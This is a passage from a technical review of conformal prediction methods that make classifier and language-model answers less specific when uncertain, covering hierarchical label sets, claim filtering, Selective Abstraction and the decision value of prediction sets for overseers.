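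A developer who already has a conformal list can turn it into a category by taking the lowest node that contains every label on it. The coverage guarantee still holds because no label is lost. But in Case B the lowest node containing coyote, lynx and wolf is carnivore, so this method has the same weakness as climbing.

Mortier and colleagues let the user set a limit, r, on how many nodes an answer may contain. Their method builds a chain of growing answers for each photograph. It starts with the most likely leaf. Then it adds the second most likely leaf, the third and so on, each time looking for the smallest answer that includes the new leaf and everything in the previous answer, using at most r nodes. The calibration examples determine how much total probability an answer needs, and the method stops at the first one that has enough. Suppose this total is 0.88. In Case B the chains are:

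- r = 1: coyote (0.40), carnivore (1.00)
- r = 2: coyote (0.40), coyote and lynx (0.73), canine and lynx (0.92)
- r = 3: coyote (0.40), coyote and lynx (0.73), coyote, lynx and wolf (0.89)

The outputs are therefore "carnivore", "canine or lynx" and "coyote, lynx or wolf". Each answer in a chain contains the one before it, so the usual proof of marginal coverage applies. An algorithm that works from the leaves upwards finds the smallest combination exactly and quickly when r is small.

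Mortier and colleagues hit the target exactly by sometimes returning the previous answer at random, as adaptive prediction sets do. This matters much more on a tree than on a list, because moving up a tree often adds a lot of probability at once. Their simpler method, which returns a single node, climbs from coyote to canine to carnivore. For Case B it would return canine instead of carnivore about 29% of the time, so the same photograph could get a different answer on a second run. Without the random step, the single-node method was useless on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, because it returned all ten every time.

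*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) also caps the number of nodes at m, but does not use the chain. Its method picks the combination of up to m nodes that has the fewest leaves and a total probability of at least τ. It does this with an integer program, a standard form of optimisation in which each node is either included or left out. With τ = 0.88, Case B gives the same three outputs as before for m = 1, 2 and 3.

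The broader categories in one experiment are ranges of years rather than groups from biology or a dictionary. A language model had to give the year a building called 7 Lincoln Square was completed. The correct answer was 1979. An ordinary conformal list contained 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. With one range allowed and a 90% target, the method returned 1979–2019. With up to four ranges allowed, it returned 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019, which is shorter than the ordinary list but includes two more years.

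Without the chain, lowering τ can replace one answer with a completely different one, as in the switch from canine to lynx above. The usual way of finding the cut-off then fails, because a lower τ may produce fewer misses rather than more. Zhang and colleagues instead test a fixed series of values for τ, starting with the most cautious and working down. They count the misses on the calibration set for each value, stop at the first failed test, and keep the previous value.

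They offer two tests. The first aims at marginal coverage and allows up to (n+1)α misses among n calibration cases. As printed, this limit is at least one miss too high. With 19 photographs and α = 0.10, it allows two misses, whereas the ordinary cut-off allowed only one. For a plain list, two misses would mean coverage of 17/20, or 85%. The difference is negligible with hundreds of examples.

The second test is stricter, so that coverage falls below the target for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. With 200 examples, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, it allows only 10 misses.

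### Hierarchical Conformal Classification

A cap treats one name and four names as equally good, so long as both are within the limit. Hierarchical Conformal Classification (HCC), the method of den Hengst and colleagues, puts a price on both names and leaves. Among the answers that meet the coverage requirement, it picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost = number of nodes shown + β × number of leaves covered.

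The user chooses β. A high value favours specific answers and a low one favours short answers. For Case B, three possible outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Probability | Nodes | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carnivore | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 1 + 6β |
| canine, lynx | 0.92 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4β |
| coyote, lynx, wolf | 0.89 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3β |

The single category has the lowest objective value when β is below 0.5, the mixed answer when β is between 0.5 and 1, and the list when β is above 1. This comparison shows only how the objective ranks three given answers. Which answers are available depends on the calibration.

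HCC finds its candidates by dividing up the tree in different ways. Each division, which den Hengst and colleagues call a non-overlapping leaf cover, is a set of nodes that together cover every leaf, with no node an ancestor of another. The six-animal tree has five covers. Canine can appear whole or as three separate animals, and so can feline, which gives four covers. The fifth is carnivore alone. For each cover, HCC treats the nodes as ordinary labels and keeps those that pass a cut-off.

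The 19 calibration photographs gave a cut-off of 0.85, which means keeping every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Applied to Case B, it gives:

| Cover | Nodes kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| all six animals | coyote, lynx, wolf | 3 + 3β |
| canine; lynx, bobcat, cat | canine, lynx | 2 + 4β |
| coyote, wolf, dog; feline | coyote, wolf, feline | 3 + 5β |
| canine, feline | canine, feline | 2 + 6β |
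| carnivore | carnivore | 1 + 6β |

The third and fourth answers can never be the best choice because another row has the same number of nodes and fewer leaves. Only the three outputs already compared remain.

Calibrating each cover separately can leave HCC's final answers with coverage well below 90%. Each cover would have 90% coverage on its own, but the five would miss on different photographs. For each photograph, HCC picks the answer with the lowest penalty of the five, and an answer's penalty is often low because it leaves out the true animal.

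To correct for this, HCC takes each calibration photograph's worst nonconformity score across all the covers and sets one cut-off from those scores. In at least 90% of new cases, all the candidate answers then contain the true animal, so whichever one the software picks will contain it. The correction needs no extra computation because a broad node is always at least as probable as any leaf under it. The worst score therefore always comes from the leaves, and the shared cut-off is the same as the ordinary one. This is why the example could use 0.85 for every cover.

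The drawback of the shared cut-off is that HCC can shorten the ordinary list but never make it more specific. If a leaf passes the cut-off, so does every node above it, so each candidate covers at least the leaves on the ordinary list. A broad node can also pass when none of its leaves does. If lynx, bobcat and cat had probabilities of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, the ordinary list would contain no felines, but "feline" would pass with 0.18.

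The number of covers grows rapidly with the size of the tree. A tree that splits in two at every step has 677 covers when it has 16 leaves and 458,330 when it has 32. For large trees, den Hengst and colleagues consider only one cover per level, made up of all the nodes at that depth and any leaves that end above it. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the candidates may no longer include the answer that a search of all covers would select.

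### How specific the answers are in practice

Mortier and colleagues tested their methods on six datasets with a 90% coverage target. The table shows the average number of leaves covered for four of the datasets. Coverage was between 89.9% and 90.1% throughout. The list uses the simple score 1 − p.

| Data | Leaf labels | List | One node | Up to three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 10 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
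| Mouse brain cells, gene activity | 93 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Caltech-256, photographs | 256 | 1.9 | 44.7 | 20.3 |
| PlantCLEF 2015, plant photographs | 1,000 | 25.5 | 520.9 | 389.7 |

With ten categories, using up to three nodes is only slightly worse than using a list. But with a thousand plant species and a classifier that is right only 42% of the time, a single node covers more than half the species on average. An overseer would find that nearly useless, although a list of 25 species isn't easy to use either.

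The comparison by den Hengst and colleagues on ImageNet, which has 1,000 leaf categories in a much deeper tree, used a 98% target:

| Method | Coverage | Nodes shown | Leaves covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal list | 98.1% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Lowest node containing the list | at least 98.1% | 1.0 | 344.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to four nodes | 99.0% | 3.0 | 368.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to eight nodes | 98.5% | 5.0 | 269.8 |
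| HCC | 98.8% | 3.7 | 85.9 |
| HCC without the correction | 93.2% | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row shows how choosing among separately calibrated covers affects the guarantee. With the correction, HCC reduces 11 names to fewer than four, but its answers cover nearly eight times as many leaves on average. The standard deviation is 222 leaves, so many answers are much narrower than the average and some cover a large part of the tree.

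The method of Zhang and colleagues does poorly here even though it minimises the number of leaves. One likely reason is that it has the same problem as adaptive prediction sets when there are many labels. To reach a total probability close to 1, an answer must include hundreds of labels with tiny probabilities, scattered over the tree, and a few nodes can cover them only if those nodes are very broad. HCC checks each node against a cut-off, so it can ignore most of those labels.

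It was also slow. The version with up to eight nodes took nearly 23 hours on ImageNet, compared with about 16 minutes for HCC and under two seconds for the plain list. In a second test, on Wikipedia abstracts with 14 topics, it reached 99.38% coverage against a target of 99.97%. The developer has to choose the values of τ in advance, and den Hengst and colleagues warn that these may not include one that is cautious enough.

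HCC leads on cost partly because it is designed to minimise cost, and the result depends on β. On ImageNet, den Hengst and colleagues used β = 0.04, so one extra name adds as much to the cost as 25 extra leaves. Their rule of thumb is to set β to 1 divided by the median number of leaves under the broader nodes. On the six-animal tree, this gives β = 1/3, and HCC would output "carnivore" for Case B. A developer who follows the rule could get answers that have a low cost but are of no use to an ecologist.

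### When the confusion cuts across the tree

Taxonomies usually group things by descent or meaning, but image classifiers confuse things that look alike. Mortier and colleagues give the example of a photograph of *Lotus corniculatus*, a small yellow-flowered relative of the pea. When the system could name only one node of the tree, it named the top one, which covers all 1,000 species. When it could name up to three, it gave the correct species along with a wild tulip and *Ficaria verna*, a relative of the buttercup. All three have yellow flowers, but they belong to different families.

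This also helps explain why three nodes still cover 390 plant species on average. The plant taxonomy has only families, genera and species below the top. If the candidates come from four families, three nodes can cover them only if one is the top. Allowing more nodes helps, but the answer then becomes a list again.

Another remedy is to add groupings. If a system can narrow a blurred picture only to dog or cat, the narrowest category covering both in a taxonomy by descent is carnivore, but a node for domestic animals would cover exactly those two. Each animal would then have two parent categories, so the taxonomy would no longer be a tree. HCC and the method of Zhang and colleagues allow this, but the method of Mortier and colleagues doesn't. A new grouping also has to mean something to the overseer, and the HCC paper's only evidence on what readers prefer is its own researchers' ratings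 of the outputs.

### Calibrating each level or only the leaves

An overseer may want an answer at every level, such as "canine" together with "coyote or wolf". A developer can calibrate a separate set for each level, or calibrate only the leaf sets and then include every family that has at least one leaf in the set.

*Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (Pérez-Jove, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on the security task of identifying a remote computer's operating system from its network traffic. The researchers used 109,663 records of connections to servers at a Czech university, with labels at three levels: 12 families such as Windows, 50 major versions such as Windows 10, and 88 minor versions. They trained a neural network for each level and repeated the test with 50 random splits of the data.

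| Target coverage | Family coverage: separate / projected | Average family set size: separate / projected | Contradictory sets: separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.0% / 99.2% | 1.111 / 1.375 | 39.5% |
| 95% | 95.0% / 98.0% | 0.986 / 1.195 | 30.4% |
| 90% | 90.0% / 96.3% | 0.915 / 1.063 | 23.7% |
| 80% | 79.9% / 93.7% | 0.805 / 1.016 | 33.6% |

Separate calibration meets the target almost exactly at each level and gives smaller family sets. But at a 90% target, the sets contradicted each other in nearly a quarter of cases. For example, they could include a version of Android but not the Android family, or Windows 11 but none of its minor versions. Projected sets never contradict each other, because they all come from the same leaf set.

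Projected sets contain the right family more often than the target requires because a leaf set can miss the right version and still include another from the same family. If the software lists two versions of Windows 10 and the computer runs a third, the leaf set misses the right version, but the projected set still contains "Windows". The family sets are also larger because a single doubtful version of Android is enough to add the Android family, even when a network trained on families would have ruled it out.

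Separate calibration at 90% guarantees 90% coverage at each level on its own. If the misses at the three levels fell on different cases, all three sets would be right only 70% of the time. With projection, all the sets are right whenever the leaf set is, so the 90% guarantee applies to the three levels together.

The smaller family sets are also less of an advantage than they seem. They averaged 0.915 families, and only empty sets can bring the average below 1, so at least 8.5% of them named no family. Most of the 10% of sets that missed the correct family were therefore empty. Empty sets also account for some of the contradictions, since a set may be empty at one level and not at the next.

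Pérez-Jove and colleagues recommend projected sets for automatic access rules, which can't act on a contradiction. They suggest that separate calibration may be better for human analysts. An analyst often needs only the family to send an incident to the right team, and could use expert knowledge to resolve contradictions. The study didn't include any analysts, though, and at a 90% target they would face a contradiction in almost one case in four.

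## How can language models give several candidates or less specific answers?

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of labels, so software can score every label and keep those that pass a cut-off. The same method works for a language model when a question has a few set answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the score 1 − p for exam questions with four possible answers.

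Language models usually write free text. Mohri and Hashimoto explain in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) that scoring every possible text is infeasible, and that the resulting prediction sets would be too large to use. Different wordings can also mean the same thing. If the question is where someone was born, "Kyiv", "Kiev" and "the capital of Ukraine" are the same answer, but a program that compares only the letters would count three answers and overstate the model's uncertainty.

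A single reply can also contain many claims. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found that biographies written by five language models contained an average of 50 claims each. If each claim had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a biography with 50 claims would have only an 8% chance of being free of errors. A reader would learn very little from one confidence figure for the whole text, and if the model abstained, the reader would lose dozens of true statements because of a few false ones.

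Free text doesn't come with a taxonomy either. To back off, the system has to write the broader answer itself.

### Sampling several answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Conformal language modeling, which Victor Quach and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this variation to build a set of answers without listing every possible text. It samples answers until the set probably contains an acceptable one. This guarantee applies to the set as a whole, not to any single answer in it.

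Mohri and Hashimoto object that sets of whole texts are hard to interpret and act on. That seems right for anything longer than a sentence. An overseer who receives five biographies of the same person has to compare them line by line to find where they conflict.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, returns a single text. It treats a statement as a prediction set whose members don't have to be listed. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every place in Kentucky, much as "canine" covers coyote, wolf and dog. The statement is true exactly when Lincoln's real birthplace is in that set, so a guarantee that the set contains the truth is also a guarantee that the statement is correct.

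In one set of experiments, GPT-4 answered a question and then split its answer into separate claims. The best way to score the claims was to sample five more answers and count how many contained each claim. The software removed every claim that scored below a cut-off, and GPT-4 joined the rest into a new text.

The software sets the cut-off using calibration questions for which people have marked each claim as supported or not. Suppose an answer has four claims that appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the extra samples, and the claim that appears in 2 is false. The lowest safe cut-off for this answer is just above 2, which also removes the true claim that appears in only one sample. The software finds this number for every calibration question, sorts the results and picks one cut-off from the list, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

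With probability at least 1 − α, everything left in the answer to a new question is then correct according to the chosen reference, such as Wikipedia. Like marginal coverage, this guarantee is an average over questions. It doesn't ensure that anything will be left, because an empty answer counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections and checked the claims by hand. For biographies, the share of answers without an unsupported claim rose from less than a third to about 80%, but the filter removed about half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount and the filter removed only a tenth of the claims. With so few calibration questions, the result depended a good deal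 on which ones they drew, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Later work deals with two weaknesses of the method. One is that a single cut-off for all questions can be too strict for some topics and too lenient for others. When Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated on inventions and landmarks together, texts about inventions were free of errors more often than the target required and texts about landmarks less often. They then trained a small network to estimate from a question's wording how strict the cut-off should be, rescaled the claims' scores accordingly, and calibrated on separate data. This brought both topics closer to the target, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

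The other weakness is that claims can depend on each other. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show a filtered solution to a problem about a straight line. The filter deleted one of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, which sets "these" equal. Each remaining line passed as correct, but a reader couldn't follow the argument. Their method uses a language model to map which steps rely on which, and keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it relies on. The guarantee then covers both whether each remaining step is true and whether it follows from the steps before it. At a 90% target, the method still kept at least 80% of the claims.

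Removing a whole claim also discards any part of it that is sound. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 gave an exact date of birth and a birthplace for the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. Filtering removed all mention of his birth, though the model might well have been able to give the correct decade or country.

### Why not just add "probably"?

A language model that is unsure of an exact date can answer "in 1879", which shows that the day and month are in doubt but the year is not. Ellinger and Groh point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show which part is in doubt. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme add in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) that even "I think there is an 80% chance" is ambiguous, because it could describe how sure the model is or how often such answers are right,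 and the two may differ.

Ordinary tests of language models give little credit for less specific answers. If the reference answer is a full date, a marking program may count the correct year alone as wrong. Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva therefore proposed multi-granularity question answering in 2024. Their dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, gives several correct answers to each question, from narrow to broad. For example, a model can identify the author of *The Golden Gate* as "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist".

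They also proposed a method for producing such answers, DRAG ("decoding with response aggregation"). It has the model answer the same question several times, then uses a further prompt to get the most specific answer consistent with all the replies. If the replies are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the result should be Germany. If the replies have nothing meaningful in common, the result should be "I don't know".

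DRAG is simple and needs no taxonomy. But one stray reply can make the answer much broader. For example, a single "Vienna" among nineteen German cities would change the answer from "Germany" to "Europe". DRAG also offers no guarantee, because it never compares the answers with the truth.

### Conformal linguistic calibration

Jiang and colleagues start from samples too, but they use labelled questions to decide how vague an answer has to be. Their method, conformal linguistic calibration, has five steps:

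1. Sample 100 answers to the question. The experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.
2. Have a language model group the answers that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group.
3. Start with the largest group and add others, closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 was the more frequent reply.
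4. For each of these growing sets, have a stronger model write one claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it.
5. Use labelled questions to choose how many of the 100 samples the claim must cover.

Unlike ordinary prediction sets, these sets add answers by similarity rather than by frequency. The researchers found that a set built by frequency was hard to describe in one phrase, since its members might have little in common. In the writing step, they had to present the set as the beliefs of a person who could be mistaken. Otherwise the stronger model tended to ignore answers it could identify as false, and the claim no longer reflected the smaller model's uncertainty.

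When a language model writes a claim to cover a larger set of answers, the claim may not be broader than the previous one. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a calibration method that doesn't require errors to fall steadily as the set grows. The method guarantees that the share of wrong answers to new questions stays below a chosen limit, with a chosen probability over the draw of calibration questions.

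The method's answers became more accurate as they became vaguer, both on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and on 4,289 questions from Google searches. On the half of the questions kept for testing, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower edge, so the answers were not much vaguer than the target required. Simply asking Llama to be less specific worked badly, because it often replaced a name with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence the prompt asked for.

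The small model was also more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, a much stronger model that scored 38.2%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues instructed their automatic marker to accept any answer consistent with the truth. If asked who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, a model could answer "somebody" and be marked correct. A system can therefore do well on such a test with answers that contain almost no information. Jiang and colleagues give examples of how specific the answers remained but don't measure it. In one example, "Kyiv" becomes "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which is still informative.

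They then trained Llama on 3,770 of these rewritten claims to make a claim vaguer in one step. On biographies, which were not in the training data, the rewritten claims were more often correct, and the model followed the requested confidence level better than before. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. For a Miguel Díaz born on May 8, 1994, it gave the full date when asked for a guess and only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it gave the useless and arguably meaningless answer that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". The guarantee doesn't cover these biographies because the calibration used other kinds of questions.

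### Selective Abstraction

Goren and colleagues have extended the idea behind their climbing rule for image classifiers to long texts. Their method, Selective Abstraction, replaces each doubtful claim with a broader one and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. They motivate it with a 2023 advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard, in which Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without the words "very first". Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake became known.

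A single language model writes a reply, splits it into claims and gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100. For every claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of broader versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores those too. The software keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, and the same model combines the selected claims into a text.

Suppose a model writes that the aviator Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, and gives this an invented score of 60. It might give "in July 1897" a score of 72, "in 1897" a score of 88 and "in the 1890s" a score of 97. At a threshold of 85, the text would read that she was born in 1897, while the removal method would leave out her birth.

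To evaluate the results, Goren and colleagues measure the risk, which is the share of claims that a fact-checking program cannot support from Wikipedia, and the retained information. The information in a claim depends on how many things of the same kind it fits:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of all such things).

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. An answer's score is the measure in bits that Deng and colleagues used for photographs, divided by its largest possible value. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the first with the second retains about 70% of the information. The database is incomplete, and in a sample of retained-information values, only about half were within 0.05 of estimates based on web research.

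Raising the threshold lowers the risk but also reduces the amount of information retained. Plotting risk against retained information gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve means fewer errors for the same amount of retained information. The researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on varied subjects from the LongFact benchmark. The table shows how much smaller the area was with Selective Abstraction than with two alternatives: removing doubtful claims, and claim-by-claim revision, which asks the model to rewrite each doubtful claim without first producing a series of broader versions.

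| Model | Against removal: FactScore / LongFact | Against revision: FactScore / LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61% / 10.65% | 17.28% / 13.62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26% / 20.40% | −0.36% / 7.59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81% / 13.95% | 11.31% / 12.19% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.22% / 11.25% | 3.11% / 2.97% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.47% / 9.93% | 4.34% / 5.06% |

Broadening beat removal for every model on both benchmarks. Its margins over revision were smaller, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from rewriting doubtful claims one at a time, and less from the ordered series. Goren and colleagues also compared five methods that give one fixed result instead of a curve: DRAG, asking the model to check its own answer, instructing it to match detail to certainty, revising the whole reply once, and revising it several times. At the same level of retained information, Selective Abstraction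 had a lower risk in every comparison except one, where a single round of revision did slightly better for gpt-oss-20b.

In one of the examples, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor, and 70% of the original claims were unsupported. At a threshold of 75, this fell to 38%, with 68% of the information retained. The text now gave Cukor's birth only as "in the 1890s", but it still said he died on August 11, 1993, ten years too late, because the model was confident about that date. At a threshold of 98, the text ended with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Only 17% of the claims in this version were unsupported, but just 18% of the information was left.

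Whether readers prefer the broader text depends on how reliable the original was. Goren and colleagues had another language model judge 100 pairs of replies for usefulness, and it preferred the broader version in 58 cases and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2's replies, however, it preferred the original in 12 cases and the broader version in 3, with five ties. These replies often had no serious error to remove, so broadening them mostly removed detail. The method may therefore be less useful as models become more accurate, at least on questions as easy as these.

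### Choosing the threshold

In a test with ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b, 64% of the claims kept at a threshold of 80 were unsupported, compared with 81% in the original replies. The model's scores were useful for ranking claims, since they placed a correct claim above an incorrect one about three times in four. But they were poor estimates of the chance that a claim was correct, so a threshold of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the remaining claims will be right.

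Goren and colleagues therefore use labelled claims to set the threshold, as they do for their climbing rule. According to their theorem, the risk for new claims is then very likely to be within a stated margin of the target, α.

This guarantee applies to individual claims, whereas conformal factuality covers whole replies. With α = 0.10, a biography with 50 claims could contain five wrong ones on average and still meet the target. The theorem covers the selected claims but not the text the model then writes from them. That rewriting step seems fairly safe, since in a check of about 24,000 claims it fully preserved 96% and distorted 0.2%.

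A more serious problem is the assumption that all the claims are exchangeable. Claims from one reply tend to be right or wrong together, for example when the model has confused two people with the same name. Suppose a developer calibrates on 55 biographies with 50 claims each. If all 2,750 claims were independent, the risk would have a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points when α is 0.10. If the claims in each biography were either all right or all wrong, there would be only 55 independent examples, and the standard deviation would be 4 points. The real figure is probably in between, so a margin calculated by treating the claims as independent is likely to be too narrow.

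In the experiments, the average risk was close to the target, though individual runs varied. A threshold set on LongFact also worked acceptably on FactScore, although this isn't guaranteed. In 2026, Tianyi Huang and colleagues proposed a related method for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The method, called calibrated claim-level specificity control, also replaces unsupported claims with less specific ones.

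### Training a model to choose the granularity

All these methods need extra computation for each reply. With Selective Abstraction, gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds per biography, up from 109. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to answer at a suitable level of specificity straight away.

The main training data are questions about when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died. For each question, a model gives 20 answers, and software finds the most specific value that at least 16 of them support. If the answers give different days and months for Einstein's birth but at least 16 put it in 1879, the model learns to answer "1879". If the answers are usable but no value reaches 16, it learns to say "I don't know". The correct date doesn't affect which training answer is chosen. A smaller set of examples from GRANOLA-EQ teaches the model to give the most specific correct answer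 that it can tell apart from 20 wrong ones.

To score the results, Ellinger and Groh use a utility that rewards detail and penalises errors. A correct answer at level ℓ earns

G(ℓ) = log(Ω_prior / Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω_prior / Ω*),

where Ω_prior is the range of possibilities before the answer, Ω(ℓ) is the range that the answer leaves open and Ω* is the range left by the most specific answer. No answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years. A correct century therefore earns 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54, a month 0.73 and a day 1.

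The scores determine when adding a detail is worth the risk. If a model is certain of the year and has a probability p of getting the day right, naming the day earns 2p − 1 on average. This is more than the 0.54 for giving only the year if, and only if, p is above 0.77. A model that is unsure even of the year should name one only if its chance of being right is above 0.65. Otherwise, it should say that it doesn't know or give a broader answer.

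The researchers compared the trained models with the originals, with DRAG and with a fixed cap, which limits every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year. They chose the best cap for each model after seeing the test results, which gave the cap an advantage. The table shows average utility multiplied by 100.

| Model | Dates: original / cap / DRAG / trained | Places: original / cap / DRAG / trained |
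|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 / 3.4 / −35.8 / 3.5 | −34.1 / −7.8 / −34.7 / 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 / 15.0 / −32.6 / 29.6 | −12.0 / −4.0 / 16.6 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 / 29.3 / 36.1 / 37.5 | −19.3 / −7.8 / 18.0 / 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 / 29.9 / 20.0 / 15.5 | 19.2 / 19.2 / 19.7 / 16.5 |

Shortening Ministral's original dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%, which means many of its wrong dates had the right year. But shortening every date also removes days that were correct. The trained Ministral kept some of these days, so its utility was almost twice that of the shortened answers, although its accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.50%.

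Training beat the cap on both dates and places for the three smaller models, but only three of these six gains were statistically clear: Ministral's on dates, and LFM's and Qwen's on places. Gemma, the largest model, did worse with training than with the cap on both kinds of question, though the difference was statistically clear only for dates. DRAG beat training on places for Ministral and Qwen, but it needs 20 samples per question.

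The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer scored 0, the same as no answer, training would have lowered all four models' scores on places. A user who can easily check an answer might reasonably prefer the original model's guesses.

On other kinds of question, all four trained models gave less specific answers more often when the original model had been less confident. For example, Qwen originally named the wrong actress when asked who the actor Paul Gross is married to, but after training it correctly answered "a Canadian actress and producer". Gemma's accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ questions of types left out of training rose from 25% to 36%. But Gemma had abstained on about half of these questions before training and almost never did afterward, and many of the new answers were wrong.

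### Agreement between samples is not truth

Sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, but consistent answers can be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. All 20 answers about the death of Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, placed it in Nairobi, but he died in Mombasa. The trained model repeated both errors. Its "1898" looks the same as a well-supported year, so an overseer who has learned that the system gives less specific answers when unsure could trust that year more than the original full date.

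Neither Ellinger and Groh's training nor DRAG offers a guarantee against such errors. The conformal methods limit them on average, because the labelled examples show how often the model is confidently wrong, but they can't identify the individual cases. A filter that counts matching samples would give Urey's false birth year the highest possible score, so any cut-off that removed it would also remove every other claim. If more than a share α of replies contained an error like this, the filter could meet its guarantee only by returning empty answers.

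## What can a person rationally conclude from a prediction set?

A factory uses software to inspect machine parts from photographs. The overseer can check a part by hand, which costs 1 and finds any fault. Letting the part through costs nothing if it is sound and 3 if it is faulty. If p is the chance of a fault, letting the part through costs 3p on average, so checking costs less when p is above one third.

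Suppose the software's probabilities are calibrated and a batch of 1,000 parts looks like this:

| Parts | Chance of a fault | Faulty parts | Prediction set | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.01 | 8 | sound | let through |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | faulty, sound | let through |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40 | faulty, sound | check |

Split conformal prediction with a 99% target would give these sets, because the cut-off would keep every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An overseer who sees only the sets can't distinguish the last two groups, which call for different actions, but the probabilities would show which parts to check.

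Hullman and colleagues make this argument in general form, using statistical decision theory. A decision problem has possible states of the world, possible actions and a loss for each combination of the two. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, given what the person knows at the time, so letting a part through at 0.2 was the right choice even if it later breaks. If the person has no other information, calibrated probabilities are enough to find the best action, whatever the losses are. A prediction set doesn't rank its members, so someone who wants the lowest average loss has no single best way to use it.

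The same framework measures the value of information by how much it lowers the expected loss of an ideal decision-maker. Without the software, the overseer knows only that 6.8% of parts are faulty and lets them all through, for an expected loss of 68 × 3 = 204. If the overseer sees the sets and knows from past records that 30% of the parts with both labels are faulty, that is still below the one-third threshold for checking. The overseer again lets everything through and the loss stays at 204, so the sets are worth nothing here. With the probabilities, the overseer checks the 100 parts at 0.4 and the loss falls to 184, so the probabilities are worth 20.

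This result depends on the losses assumed. If a missed fault is a loss of 4, checking a part is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above one quarter, and an overseer with the same records would check all 200 doubtful parts. The sets would then be worth 40 and the probabilities 60.

### Strategies for choosing from a set

Most overseers don't have complete records of how often each set goes with each outcome. Hullman and colleagues formalise several ways in which a person might choose without them. For the 200 doubtful parts, with a missed fault costing 3 again, some of the strategies compare as follows:

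| What the overseer does | Assumed chance of a fault | Action | Average cost per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses calibrated probabilities | 0.2 or 0.4 | check only at 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Uses past records for this set | 0.30 | let through | 0.90 |
| Keeps the overall fault rate | 0.068 | let through | 0.90 |
| Treats both labels as equally likely | 0.50 | check | 1.00 |
| Prepares for the worst label in the set | none | check | 1.00 |

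On these parts, splitting the probability equally costs more than ignoring the sets altogether, even though it looks fair. The overseer who sticks with the overall fault rate does as well as the one with records, but only because 0.068 and 0.30 happen to fall on the same side of one third.

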